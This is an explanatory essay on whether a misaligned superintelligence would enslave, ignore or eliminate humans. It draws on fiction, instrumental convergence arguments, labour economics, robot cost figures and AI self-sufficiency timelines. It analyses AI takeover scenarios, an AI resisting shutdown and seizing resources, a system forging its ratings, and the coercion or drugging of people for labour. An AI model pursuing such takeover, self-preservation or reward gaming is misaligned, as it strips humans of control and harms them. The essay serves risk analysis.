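# Would advanced AI enslave people, ignore them or treat them as a threat?

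## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Since the nineteenth century, people have speculated about what would happen to humanity if machines became more powerful than their makers. In much of the fiction on this subject, the machines rule and people work for them. Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue instead that an AI pursuing its own goals would find machines more useful than people, and that it would harm people through indifference or because they could still interfere with it. Which outcome is more likely depends on what the machine is like, but also on what people's labour is worth, what they occupy and consume, and how much damage they could do to a machine they feared.

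### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would be just as far ahead at tasks like negotiating a treaty or designing a power station.

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Suppose a company wants to serve its customers well, so it trains a customer-service system on their ratings. The system may learn to pursue high ratings by any available means, including forging them.

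An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their agreement. An example would be AI systems gaining control of a country's army, banks and electricity grid against the government's will, with nobody able to recover them. Letting an AI run the tax office doesn't count if the government can take the office back next year.

*Indifference* means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. A route-planning program that minimises fuel will send lorries past a hospital at night if that road is shorter, because its calculation doesn't include the patients' sleep.

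An *instrumental goal* is something that a person or machine pursues because it helps with many other aims. Money is an everyday example, since someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a school both need it first.

### Four ways an AI could relate to people

A powerful AI could use people, leave them alone, remove them or care about them.

*Enslavement* means forcing people to work while keeping them alive to do it. This makes sense for an AI only if their work is worth more to it than the food, shelter and guarding they require, and if no machine can do the same work with fewer resources. An AI could also pay people or trade with them instead of using force, but only if they have something it wants.

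Removal means killing people or otherwise ending their ability to act. It takes effort and may fail, so an AI that doesn't enjoy cruelty needs a reason to attempt it beyond people being useless to it. People might occupy land or use electricity that the AI could use for something else. Or they might be dangerous to it, because they could switch it off or build a rival.

If people are neither useful nor in the way nor dangerous, an indifferent AI would leave them alone, but it could still harm them through neglect. *Neglect* here means neither using nor attacking people, but taking no care to avoid harming them, much as someone with nothing against frogs might still drain their marsh.

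Unlike the other possibilities, care does not depend on what people can do for the AI or to it. A caring AI gives weight to what happens to people for their own sake. Whether an AI cares depends on the goals its developers managed to give it.

The same AI might treat people in more than one way. It might need human workers in its first years and have no use for them later, or it might protect a few people and ignore the rest.

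### Indifference and malice

The best-known statement of the difference between indifference and malice comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about superintelligence. It appeared in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky repeated it in a 2023 essay for TIME, writing that the AI neither loves nor hates a person, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." Such an AI could kill people because it had a use for the matter in their bodies, without the hostility that most people assume a machine would need to kill them.

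He has also made the point in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. Caplan (2016) quotes his example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for such an AI, which is the paperclips it gives up by not using that person's atoms. That loss may be tiny, but an AI that gives human life no weight has no reason to accept it. Caplan, who wrote as a critic, agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

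In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could in principle care about people. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to make one do so, and that an AI that didn't care would be indifferent by default. So the remark means that an AI could be dangerous without being cruel. It doesn't rule out a benevolent AI or a cruel one.

### Horses, robots and batteries

The idea that machines might enslave people is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to engines and clocks, and argued that people were creating their own successors and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people kindly, as people feed their horses well, because they would depend on people to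 fuel them, repair them, scrap them when they died and above all build new ones. He wrote that if mankind vanished, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if they lost every farm animal and all foreign trade at once.

Butler saw that this kindness depends on the machines needing people, which they would do only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Machinery already helped to make machinery in 1863, but he thought it would be a very long time before it could do so unaided. The modern term for this is *self-sufficiency*, the point at which AI and robots can maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. Butler gives no reason why the machines would go on looking after people once they reached it. The letter is partly a joke, and it ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler returned to the idea in his satirical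 novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer complains that many people seemed willing to accept so "dishonourable" a future because they would probably be better off in it.

In Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", workers made to serve humans turn on them. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a factory manager explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". The robots are artificial people of flesh and bone, made without anything that does not help them work. They soon outnumber humans by a thousand to one. In their manifesto, they call man a parasite and order their fellow robots to kill all mankind, preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work.

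In Čapek's play, the robots kill nearly everyone but spare the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do, and enslave him to build for them. The killing turns out to be a mistake, because the robots wear out within twenty years and can't make more of themselves without a secret formula. The factory's managers had planned to bargain with the formula, but the manager's wife burned the manuscript. A year after the massacre, eight million robots have died, and their leaders offer Alquist the whole earth for knowledge he never had. The robots had killed people they still needed, which is the other side of the dependence Butler described.

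The image many people now have in mind comes from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film by the Wachowskis. Its machines occupy humans' minds with a simulated world and keep their bodies in pods as a power source, although a human body takes in more energy as food than it gives back. The plot needs the machines to have a use for people, but the captives lie still and do no labour.

The motives in these stories tend to be human. One of Čapek's robots says he wants to be master over people, and later defends the slaughter by telling Alquist to read history. The play traces the revolt to a scientist who had secretly altered some robots to make them more like human beings, and those robots led it. In his draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) criticizes a similar moment in *The Matrix*, when the program Agent Smith, unemotional until then, tells a prisoner how much humanity disgusts him and shows that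 disgust with a human facial expression. Yudkowsky argues that people evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, and that this method fails for minds with a different origin.

He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996) to show how hard the habit is to break. They gave subjects stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still retold the stories as if it had human limits, though less strongly than other subjects did with God. The experiment tests how people imagine an AI, not how one would behave, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up some human motives. But it does make stories about vengeful or domineering machines weaker evidence, because writers and audiences would find such machines natural whether or not they were likely.

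### From hostility to resources

In a history of the field, Burden et al. (2023) describe today's *alignment problem*, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, as a refinement of worries found in Butler's letter, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. They also call most thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative. The argument changed with the question of what a machine would do if it had no feelings about people at all.

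In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2016) condensed the core of the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play if someone has turned it off, so it should try to prevent people from turning it off. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this, while adults at some of his lectures stood up red in the face to object.

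The same reasoning yields other instrumental goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, observes that the robot needs computing power to run on and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will look for ways to get more of both. It also has a reason to make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one matters little. It would still usually protect the original, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of a copy's. The robot can have these tendencies without greed or a fear of death. Omohundro calls them "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them.

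Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea into a general account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It rests on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake), so a very clever machine need not have wise or kind aims. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some goals are useful means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different agents will probably pursue them. The standard examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources. Power over people is another such goal, which Bostrom's AI would seek as a means to its ends, without the emotional craving that often drives human conquerors.

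In this argument, people matter to an AI because they hold resources and might interfere with it. The paperclip maximiser has both reasons to get rid of them, since it could use the atoms in their bodies and they could switch it off. Bostrom offers it as an illustration, not as a prediction that anyone will build one. The argument so far doesn't rule out slavery, because human labour is also a resource, and an AI that wanted more resources would take it if doing so used few enough other resources. Omohundro and Bostrom replace the question of whether machines would want to dominate people with the question of whether forced human labour would serve the AI better than anything else it could do with the same food, land and attention.

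Both men reason about an idealised agent that pursues one goal consistently. We have to observe real systems to learn how closely they fit that description, and a designer may prevent a drive from appearing by counteracting it.

### What the question assumes

Anyone who asks whether an AI would enslave, ignore or fight people is assuming that it has goals of its own and the power to act on them. An AI has a goal in this sense if its actions reliably steer events towards some result. It need not have feelings or conscious wishes. Yudkowsky gives the example of a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up. The goal is the AI's own if it keeps steering towards that result even when its developers don't want it to.

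Assumptions about an AI's power also have to be kept separate from assumptions about its goals. Yudkowsky calls mixing the two the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, as in arguing that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. Concluding that an AI would enslave humanity because it could is the same mistake, and he says this applies to extermination as well.

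Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, disputes the assumption about goals. He sees no reason to build robots with drives such as self-preservation, and he thinks an AI would have no desire to take control. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that the human urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. The standard reply is Omohundro's chess robot, which was not given a drive to survive but developed one from its goal of playing chess. If LeCun is right about every powerful AI system ever built, the question of whether AI would enslave, ignore or remove people does not arise.

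## Would enslaved people serve an AI better than robots?

If an AI took over, was indifferent to people and was trying to get as much done as possible, it could force people to work or build machines. It would choose by comparing how much each option produced with the resources it required.

### The cost test

Keeping an enslaved person at work has two costs. One is the *subsistence cost*, which is what it takes to keep a person alive and able to work. The other is the cost of guarding them, so that they don't escape, slack off or sabotage the work. Enslavement pays only if

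value of the person's output > subsistence cost + guarding cost

An AI that can build robots also has to ask whether a robot would do the same job for less. The person beats the robot only if

(subsistence cost + guarding cost) ÷ person's output < cost of the robot ÷ robot's output

An enslaved person can produce more than they cost to keep and still cost more per unit of work than a machine. A prisoner who costs $5 a day to feed and guard and packs 500 boxes a day costs the AI one cent per box. If each packed box is worth ten cents, the AI gains $45 a day. But a machine that costs $20 a day and packs 4,000 boxes costs half a cent per box. As long as the AI can get enough of these machines, it has no use for the prisoner.

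An AI that owned everything would not have to pay anybody, but dollar figures are still useful as a rough measure of the land, energy, materials and machine time that each choice uses.

### People as a power source

Generating electricity, as in *The Matrix*, is the easiest use to rule out. An adult who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. A fit labourer can keep up about 75 watts of physical work through an eight-hour day, which comes to 0.6 kWh, worth six cents at $0.10 per kWh. A power station that burned the same food at 35% efficiency would produce about 1 kWh, so the AI would get more electricity from burning the food than from feeding it to a person. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) calls electricity a "highly unlikely purpose" for farming human bodies and says that people cost far more to farm than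 potatoes do.

The same calculation rules out using people for treadmills, cranks and most hauling, since an electric motor can do 0.6 kWh of work for a few cents. People would be useful to the AI as workers, if at all, for their dexterity and judgement. A motor can lift a crate, but it takes a person or a more capable machine to notice that the parts inside are upside down and turn them over.

### Robots in late 2026

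A humanoid robot is the nearest substitute for a person with hands, and published estimates of its cost run from $2 to more than $35 an hour. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with the venture capitalist Navin Chaddha, Minevich (2026) attributes much of the gap to what each estimate counts. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software and scheduled maintenance but leaves out the price of the robot. The highest figures come from early deployments, where robots worked few hours and needed a lot of human supervision. The number of hours a robot works matters as much as its price. A $90,000 robot that lasts five years costs $9 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, and $18 if it works half as long.

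Agility Robotics, an American company preparing to list on the stock market, has published a cost model for its next robot, Digit v5. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives a price of about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. That totals $400,000 over five years, or $40 an hour if the robot works one 2,000-hour shift a year.

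Agility assumes much heavier use. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the company's model has its Digit robot working about 120 hours a week for five years, or 31,000 hours at about $13 an hour. No robot has yet done this. Agility's robots at its nine customer sites have logged about 65,000 hours in total, roughly twice what the model assumes for one robot. Huxiu also points out that no company has published the price, useful hours, human interventions and savings for the same real project.

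Other robots cost less. The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer* cites a JPMorgan estimate of about $120,000 for a robot ready for supply-chain work. It also cites Elon Musk's target of $20,000 to $30,000 for Tesla's Optimus, though no one can buy one at that price today.

Most of these robots are also slower than people. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where a Kuavo humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, roughly 40% of the speed of a skilled worker, who takes about 15 seconds. Minevich reports a JPMorgan estimate that two humanoids currently match one worker. But in a logistics centre, robots from the Chinese maker Robotera went from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker, after half a year of adjustment.

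Carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons of humanoid robots and human workers, according to the Czech article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* on Centrum.cz. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. It did only this job for eleven months, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with whatever went wrong.

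### Comparing the hourly costs

For a case that favours robots, suppose Musk's target is met and a $30,000 robot works 33,000 hours in its life. Its purchase price works out to 91 cents an hour, and electricity adds 4 cents if it draws 400 watts. At half human speed, doing what a person does in an hour costs about $1.90, before maintenance.

If an AI kept a person on $3 a day, about the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and made them work ten hours a day, their labor would cost 30 cents an hour plus guarding. The AI could spend up to $16 a day on guarding each person before the robot became cheaper, though it would probably need much less. One of the $30,000 robots guarding ten people day and night would add about 23 cents to each hour of work, for a total of 53 cents.

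| Who or what does the work | Cost of one hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| Digit v5, one 2,000-hour shift a year | $80 |
| Digit v5, 31,000 hours over five years | $26 |
| $120,000 robot, 33,000 hours | $7.40 |
| $30,000 robot, 33,000 hours | $1.90 |
| Person on $3 a day, one robot guard for ten people | $0.53 |

Every robot in the table works at half human speed, and only the Digit figures include maintenance. Even if the guards cost as much as Digit, the enslaved person would cost only about $3.40 an hour.

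The claim that robots are more efficient than slaves is false at late-2026 prices for many kinds of manual work. Companies' comparisons can obscure this because they compare robots with paid workers. Agility's benchmark, for example, is a worker who costs an employer about $30 an hour. A robot can cost less than that and still cost many times more than an enslaved person who gets only food and shelter.

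The comparison may understate the cost of enslaved labor, because a person kept on $3 a day may not do much useful work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an enslaving AI as a "rational slave-owner" that would provide healthcare, food and education wherever these raised the value it could extract over the long run. Skilled work would require more of all three. If upkeep and guarding together came to $19 a day, the person would cost as much per hour as the $30,000 robot.

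Cheaper or faster robots would make the claim true. If the person's cost stayed at 53 cents, a half-speed robot would match it at a price of about $7,400, and a $30,000 robot would match it by working about 1.8 times as fast as a person. Either improvement would be plausible if an AI far better than any human engineer were working on robots, and robots that built other robots would bring the price down towards the cost of materials and energy.

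The AI might not need humanoid robots. Manufacturers want them largely because existing buildings, aisles and tools suit human bodies. Fixed robotic arms can already finish a loading cycle in 10 seconds, according to City News Service, while a skilled worker takes 15. The arms are hard to adapt when a small factory keeps changing what it makes, but an AI could design the factory around them.

Feeding a person also takes more land than powering a robot. To do ten hours' worth of human work, the half-speed robot uses 8 kWh of electricity, while the person eats only 2.9 kWh of food. But crops capture sunlight far less efficiently than solar panels do. A hectare of good wheat yields roughly 30,000 kWh of food energy a year, while a solar farm of the same size yields several hundred thousand kWh of electricity. An AI that was short of land would therefore do better with the robot.

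### When forced labour has paid

Human slave owners faced a similar choice between slaves and hired workers. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that owning people pays when land is plentiful and labour is scarce. If anyone can start a farm, landowners have to pay workers at least what they could earn on their own land, which leaves almost no profit. A landowner who can stop workers from leaving can take everything they produce above subsistence. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three.

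Russia was his main example. In the sixteenth century, the state needed a large class of soldiers and paid them in land, which was worth little without peasants to farm it. Then the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country to settle there. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had made much the same argument in 1900, using evidence from many societies. Domar thought Nieboer claimed too much, because free land alone produces free farmers, as it did in the American North. Forced labor also requires someone with the power to stop workers from leaving.

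Domar's theory also explains how slavery can end even if nobody objects to it. As population grows and land runs short, wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and may work better, so owning people no longer brings any advantage. *The Roads To and From Serfdom* (Lagerlöf, 2002) adds guards to this reasoning. Guards need food but don't grow any, so a slave society needs a surplus large enough to feed them. Once wages are low enough, the owner does better to dismiss the guards, free the slaves and hire them as workers.

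The historical record only partly fits Domar's hypothesis. By Lagerlöf's figures, about 80% of the captives in the Atlantic slave trade went to the Caribbean and Brazil and 0.5% went to densely populated mainland Europe, but the Caribbean and Brazil also had the right climate for sugar. Klein and Ogilvie found that economic fundamentals helped to shape serfdom in Bohemia, though politics could matter too. The hypothesis fails most clearly in England, where the Black Death made labour very scarce but serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis could not explain why.

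Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) offer an explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. In their model, an employer offers a worker a contract and at the same time decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning any means of coercion, from armed guards to confiscated identity papers. A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the worker's *outside option* (how well off they would be elsewhere) and *g* is the harm the employer can do them before they get away. The worker accepts any contract worth at least that much, so an employer with more guns can offer worse terms.

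In this model, scarce labour makes coercion more rewarding by raising the price of what workers produce, but less rewarding by improving workers' alternatives, for instance through higher wages in nearby towns. Coercion increases only if the price effect is stronger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in Eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as population fell, the loss of people probably did more to raise crop prices than to improve workers' alternatives.

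### An AI that can build its own workers

Of Domar's conditions, scarce labour is the most likely to disappear. He notes in a footnote that slave breeders could keep making money because land was abundant and humans multiply slowly. A child needs perhaps fifteen years of food before doing a full day's work, which costs about $16,000 even at $3 a day. An AI with deserts and seabeds to develop would have far more land than workers, much as the Russian state did, but it could build workers instead of forcing people to work. Once robots can make more robots, the AI can keep adding them until another worker is hardly worth its cost. Its economy would then resemble Domar's crowded country, where nobody gains by owning people.

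In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, plentiful robots would weaken the case for coercion by lowering the price of anything that people could make. The case would probably also be strengthened by people having worse alternatives to working for the AI, because an AI that had taken over would control the farms and the electricity. But worse alternatives would make people easier to exploit without making their work worth more than their food. If the AI did want their work, Lagerlöf's reasoning suggests that it could do without most of the guards, since people with no other way to eat would work for their meals.

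Technology could also keep slavery profitable for longer. Domar points out that the cotton gin greatly increased the profits of slavery in the American South. An AI might also make slavery more profitable by watching thousands of people through cheap cameras and instructing each of them through an earpiece, which would reduce the cost of guards and let unskilled people do skilled work.

Slavery has sometimes outlived the conditions that produced it. *Economics of Slavery in the Eighteenth-Century Cape Colony*, a study of wine and wheat farms in southern Africa, separates the causes of slavery's emergence from those of its persistence, because the farmers who came to rely on slaves had not created the demand that started it. An AI could likewise have a captive workforce left over from the years before machines could run the economy alone. But if it cared only about output, it would have no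 sentimental or social reason to keep that workforce once robots became cheaper.

### Is slavery "sub-optimal"?

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how sentient superintelligences (those capable of experience) would judge humanity. In an appendix on the worst things they might do, Van Belle calls slavery "likely a sub-optimal way to extract physical or mental labour from humans" and gives three reasons.

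The first reason is that robots are much cheaper, better and more reliable at physical work, though Van Belle gives no figures. This is already true for heavy lifting and for repetitive work in a purpose-built factory. For work that needs hands and adaptability, 2026 prices contradict it, and it will become true only if robots improve a good deal. A superintelligence could probably make those improvements, so the claim is more plausible about future robots than about current ones.

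Van Belle's second reason is that a superintelligence would not need forced mental work from people, which follows almost directly from what a superintelligence is. But if computing power were scarce, the AI might leave some simple judgements to people, even if it were better at them, and use its computing power for harder problems. This is the principle of comparative advantage. It does not tell us whether the AI would use force to get those judgements.

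Van Belle's third reason is that subtler methods exist, such as "happy pills", manipulation and brainwashing. This is an argument against chains and whips, but it does little to show that people would be free. Someone an AI has drugged into working contentedly has not meaningfully agreed to the work. In the cost test, such methods take fewer resources than guards, so they make people's labour more attractive to the AI. An AI would use them only if it wanted that labour, which contradicts Van Belle's other two reasons.

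### Enslavement for its own sake

The cost test assumes that the AI wants people for what they produce, but human masters have often had other motives as well. Adam Smith thought that people's love of domineering over others helped explain why they kept slaves even where free workers would have been more profitable. Domar mentions prestige as a reason slavery might persist after it stopped being profitable. He notes that in Russian fiction of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depends less on acres than on the number of "souls", or registered male peasants, that he owns.

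An AI that valued domination in this way would not care that robots were cheaper, because ruling robots would not satisfy it. Cost would limit only how many people it kept. Such an AI is possible under the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with great intelligence. The goal might come from the human writing that the AI learned from, or from a human ruler who wanted subjects and had an obedient AI to control them. But this is one of a vast number of possible goals, and neither intelligence nor a desire for resources leads to it.

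People would also be irreplaceable if the AI's goal specifically involved them. The customer-service system that learned to pursue high ratings would not need customers if forged ratings satisfied it. But if only ratings from living humans counted, robots could not supply them, and a powerful version of the system might keep people alive to press the rating button all day.

Van Belle suggests, more hopefully, that superintelligences might value people for experiences they could not reproduce themselves, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. He admits in a footnote that being valued can be harmful, as it is for rhinoceroses, which humans value for their horns.

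Force might not get the AI what it wanted in these cases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion is common in low-skill work that takes effort, and rare in work that depends on care. An AI could force people to press a button, which is the first kind of work. But if its goal required people to be sincerely pleased, threats would defeat that goal, and the AI would have to treat people well or alter their minds to make them easy to please.

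## Would an AI need people before machines could run the economy alone?

Comparing the cost of a person with the cost of a robot only makes sense if a robot can do the job. In late 2026 there are many jobs that no robot can do at any price, including some that keep AI systems running. An AI that seized power now would therefore need people, at least for a while.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for AI self-sufficiency: if every human suddenly died, could the AIs keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? Skill alone would not be enough to pass. AIs might know how to run a power station, but if people had still been doing the work, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid.

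### What keeps a data centre running

A data centre needs constant electricity and replacements for the fans, pumps and drives that wear out. Eventually it also needs new chips, which come from a long supply chain. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of the industry, starts with mines for rare earths, gallium and quartz. Refineries turn the minerals into pure silicon and special gases, other firms make blank wafers and the masks that carry the chip patterns, and fabrication plants (fabs) turn the wafers into chips. In its atlas of the same chain, Globaia counts 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

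People still do some of the work at every step:

| Step | Work that still needs people in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Building and maintaining power stations, repairing lines after storms |
| Data centres | Construction, replacing failed parts |
| Chip fabs | Repairing and adjusting the machines |
| Chip-making machines | Assembly, installation and servicing |
| Mining | Repairs and the jobs that mining machines can't finish |
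| Transport | Most driving, loading and unloading |

Semiconductor fabs are the factories closest to running without manual labor. Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* describes how a wafer goes through hundreds of steps without a person handling it, carried between machines by wheeled robots. But fabs still depend on *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that people haven't written down. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, considers what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

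Other factories have the same problem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that dozens of everyday operating decisions in manufacturing still depend on "tribal knowledge". In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asked the AI models available in spring 2025 to plan the machining of one simple part, and none produced a workable plan. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Karvonen blamed the failures on a lack of data, and better reasoning only partly makes up for that.

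Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating a skilled fab worker is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could also work out much of it for itself by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. After a takeover, teaching itself would help an AI only if it could keep its existing chips running while it learned.

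Nobody has published a count of how many people AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of dependence and track how the number falls, because an AI that needs a million people is in a very different position from one that needs a thousand.

### From earpieces to robot factories

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, call a rapid acceleration in physical production an *industrial explosion*. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases.

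In the first phase, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, so it still needs their physical labor but no longer their expertise. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, if people were willing to take part, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

The second phase brings "autonomous replicators", which are robots and factories that build more robots and factories without human labour. Robot factories can multiply by copying an existing design, whereas software improves only when someone finds a better one.

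The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things by placing individual atoms or molecules. Cotra imagines AIs eventually running on microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thinks a superintelligence might develop this technology by directing people and robots in laboratories, without first building millions of humanoid robots. In that case, AIs could stop needing human workers much sooner than progress in robotics would suggest.

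An AI's need for people would fade gradually. In another essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three milestones on the way. Suppose that people and AIs together make 100 chips a day:

- *Adequacy* comes when machines can produce anything at all alone. Without people, output falls from 100 chips to perhaps 2, where previously it would have fallen to zero.
- *Parity* comes when losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people. Output might fall to 30 chips without the AIs and to 40 without the people.
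- *Supremacy* comes when removing people raises output, say to 101 chips, because their help is no longer worth their food and the trouble of dealing with them.

If machines reached adequacy throughout the chain and could keep growing from there, they would be self-sufficient. But an AI at that point would still lose 98 of its 100 chips if it lost its people. It could survive without them, but it would have a strong reason to keep them working until machines reached supremacy.

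### How long would it take?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and Cotra suspects they aren't very useful mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI would make the existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most businesses.

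AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* responds to the point about hands by noting that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, and that robot hands are already better. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. The argument is weaker on reliability, because a redesigned factory still stops when its robots break down.

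Lee also argues from how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but reaching 99.99% proved very hard. Lee expects many jobs to go the same way, with a specialised machine doing 95% to 99% of the work and a person doing the rest. Cotra thinks the AI industry would adopt automation much faster. Once AI had the necessary skills, she expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay its use there by no more than a couple of years.

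How fast robots multiply matters as much as when they start. If the world made 10,000 useful humanoid robots a year and output doubled annually, it would take about thirteen years to reach 100 million a year. This fits Lee's estimate of ten to twenty years from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of robots. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output eventually doubling every week, which would shorten the thirteen years to thirteen weeks. They also discuss limits from natural resources. A full year of weekly doubling would multiply output about 4.5 quadrillion times, so shortages of material or energy would end it long before then.

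These figures don't measure how long an AI would depend on people after taking over. That gap between takeover and supremacy could last decades if an AI seized power in 2027 and Lee is right about robots, but there would be no gap if the AI seized power only after industry ran itself.

### AI agents that already hire people

*AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email and web browsers, have begun to hire people for physical work. The start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired some of them, but it also made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need.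 Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

Luna is not legally an employer. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the two full-time workers are employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The company also has a café in Sweden. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson, who has a product to promote, says that no human makes the decisions in these businesses. He admits that the shop and the café are messier to run than the vending machine the company started with, joking that "There's no API for a coffee maker". An API lets one program control another.

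RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people. The evidence about it is weaker than the publicity suggests. Heise's *Rent a human* notes that the figure of more than 500,000 registered workers comes from the site itself. Humans also post tasks there, and some are nonsense that probably feeds the hype.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings two weeks after the launch. Ninety-nine had arrived through channels meant for software, but this doesn't prove that they came from AIs acting independently, because a human can use the same channels. One of the 99 asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account had workers phone a public library and send the answers to an automated system. Requesters had filled very few of the places they offered.

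A larger audit in May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Almost half (48.5%) required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and nobody had verified the labels. More than half of all the listings had already been cancelled, and two rival sites had almost no jobs. The audit covers only advertisements, so it can't show how much work anyone did. A survey of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), says researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and over time before generalising from them.

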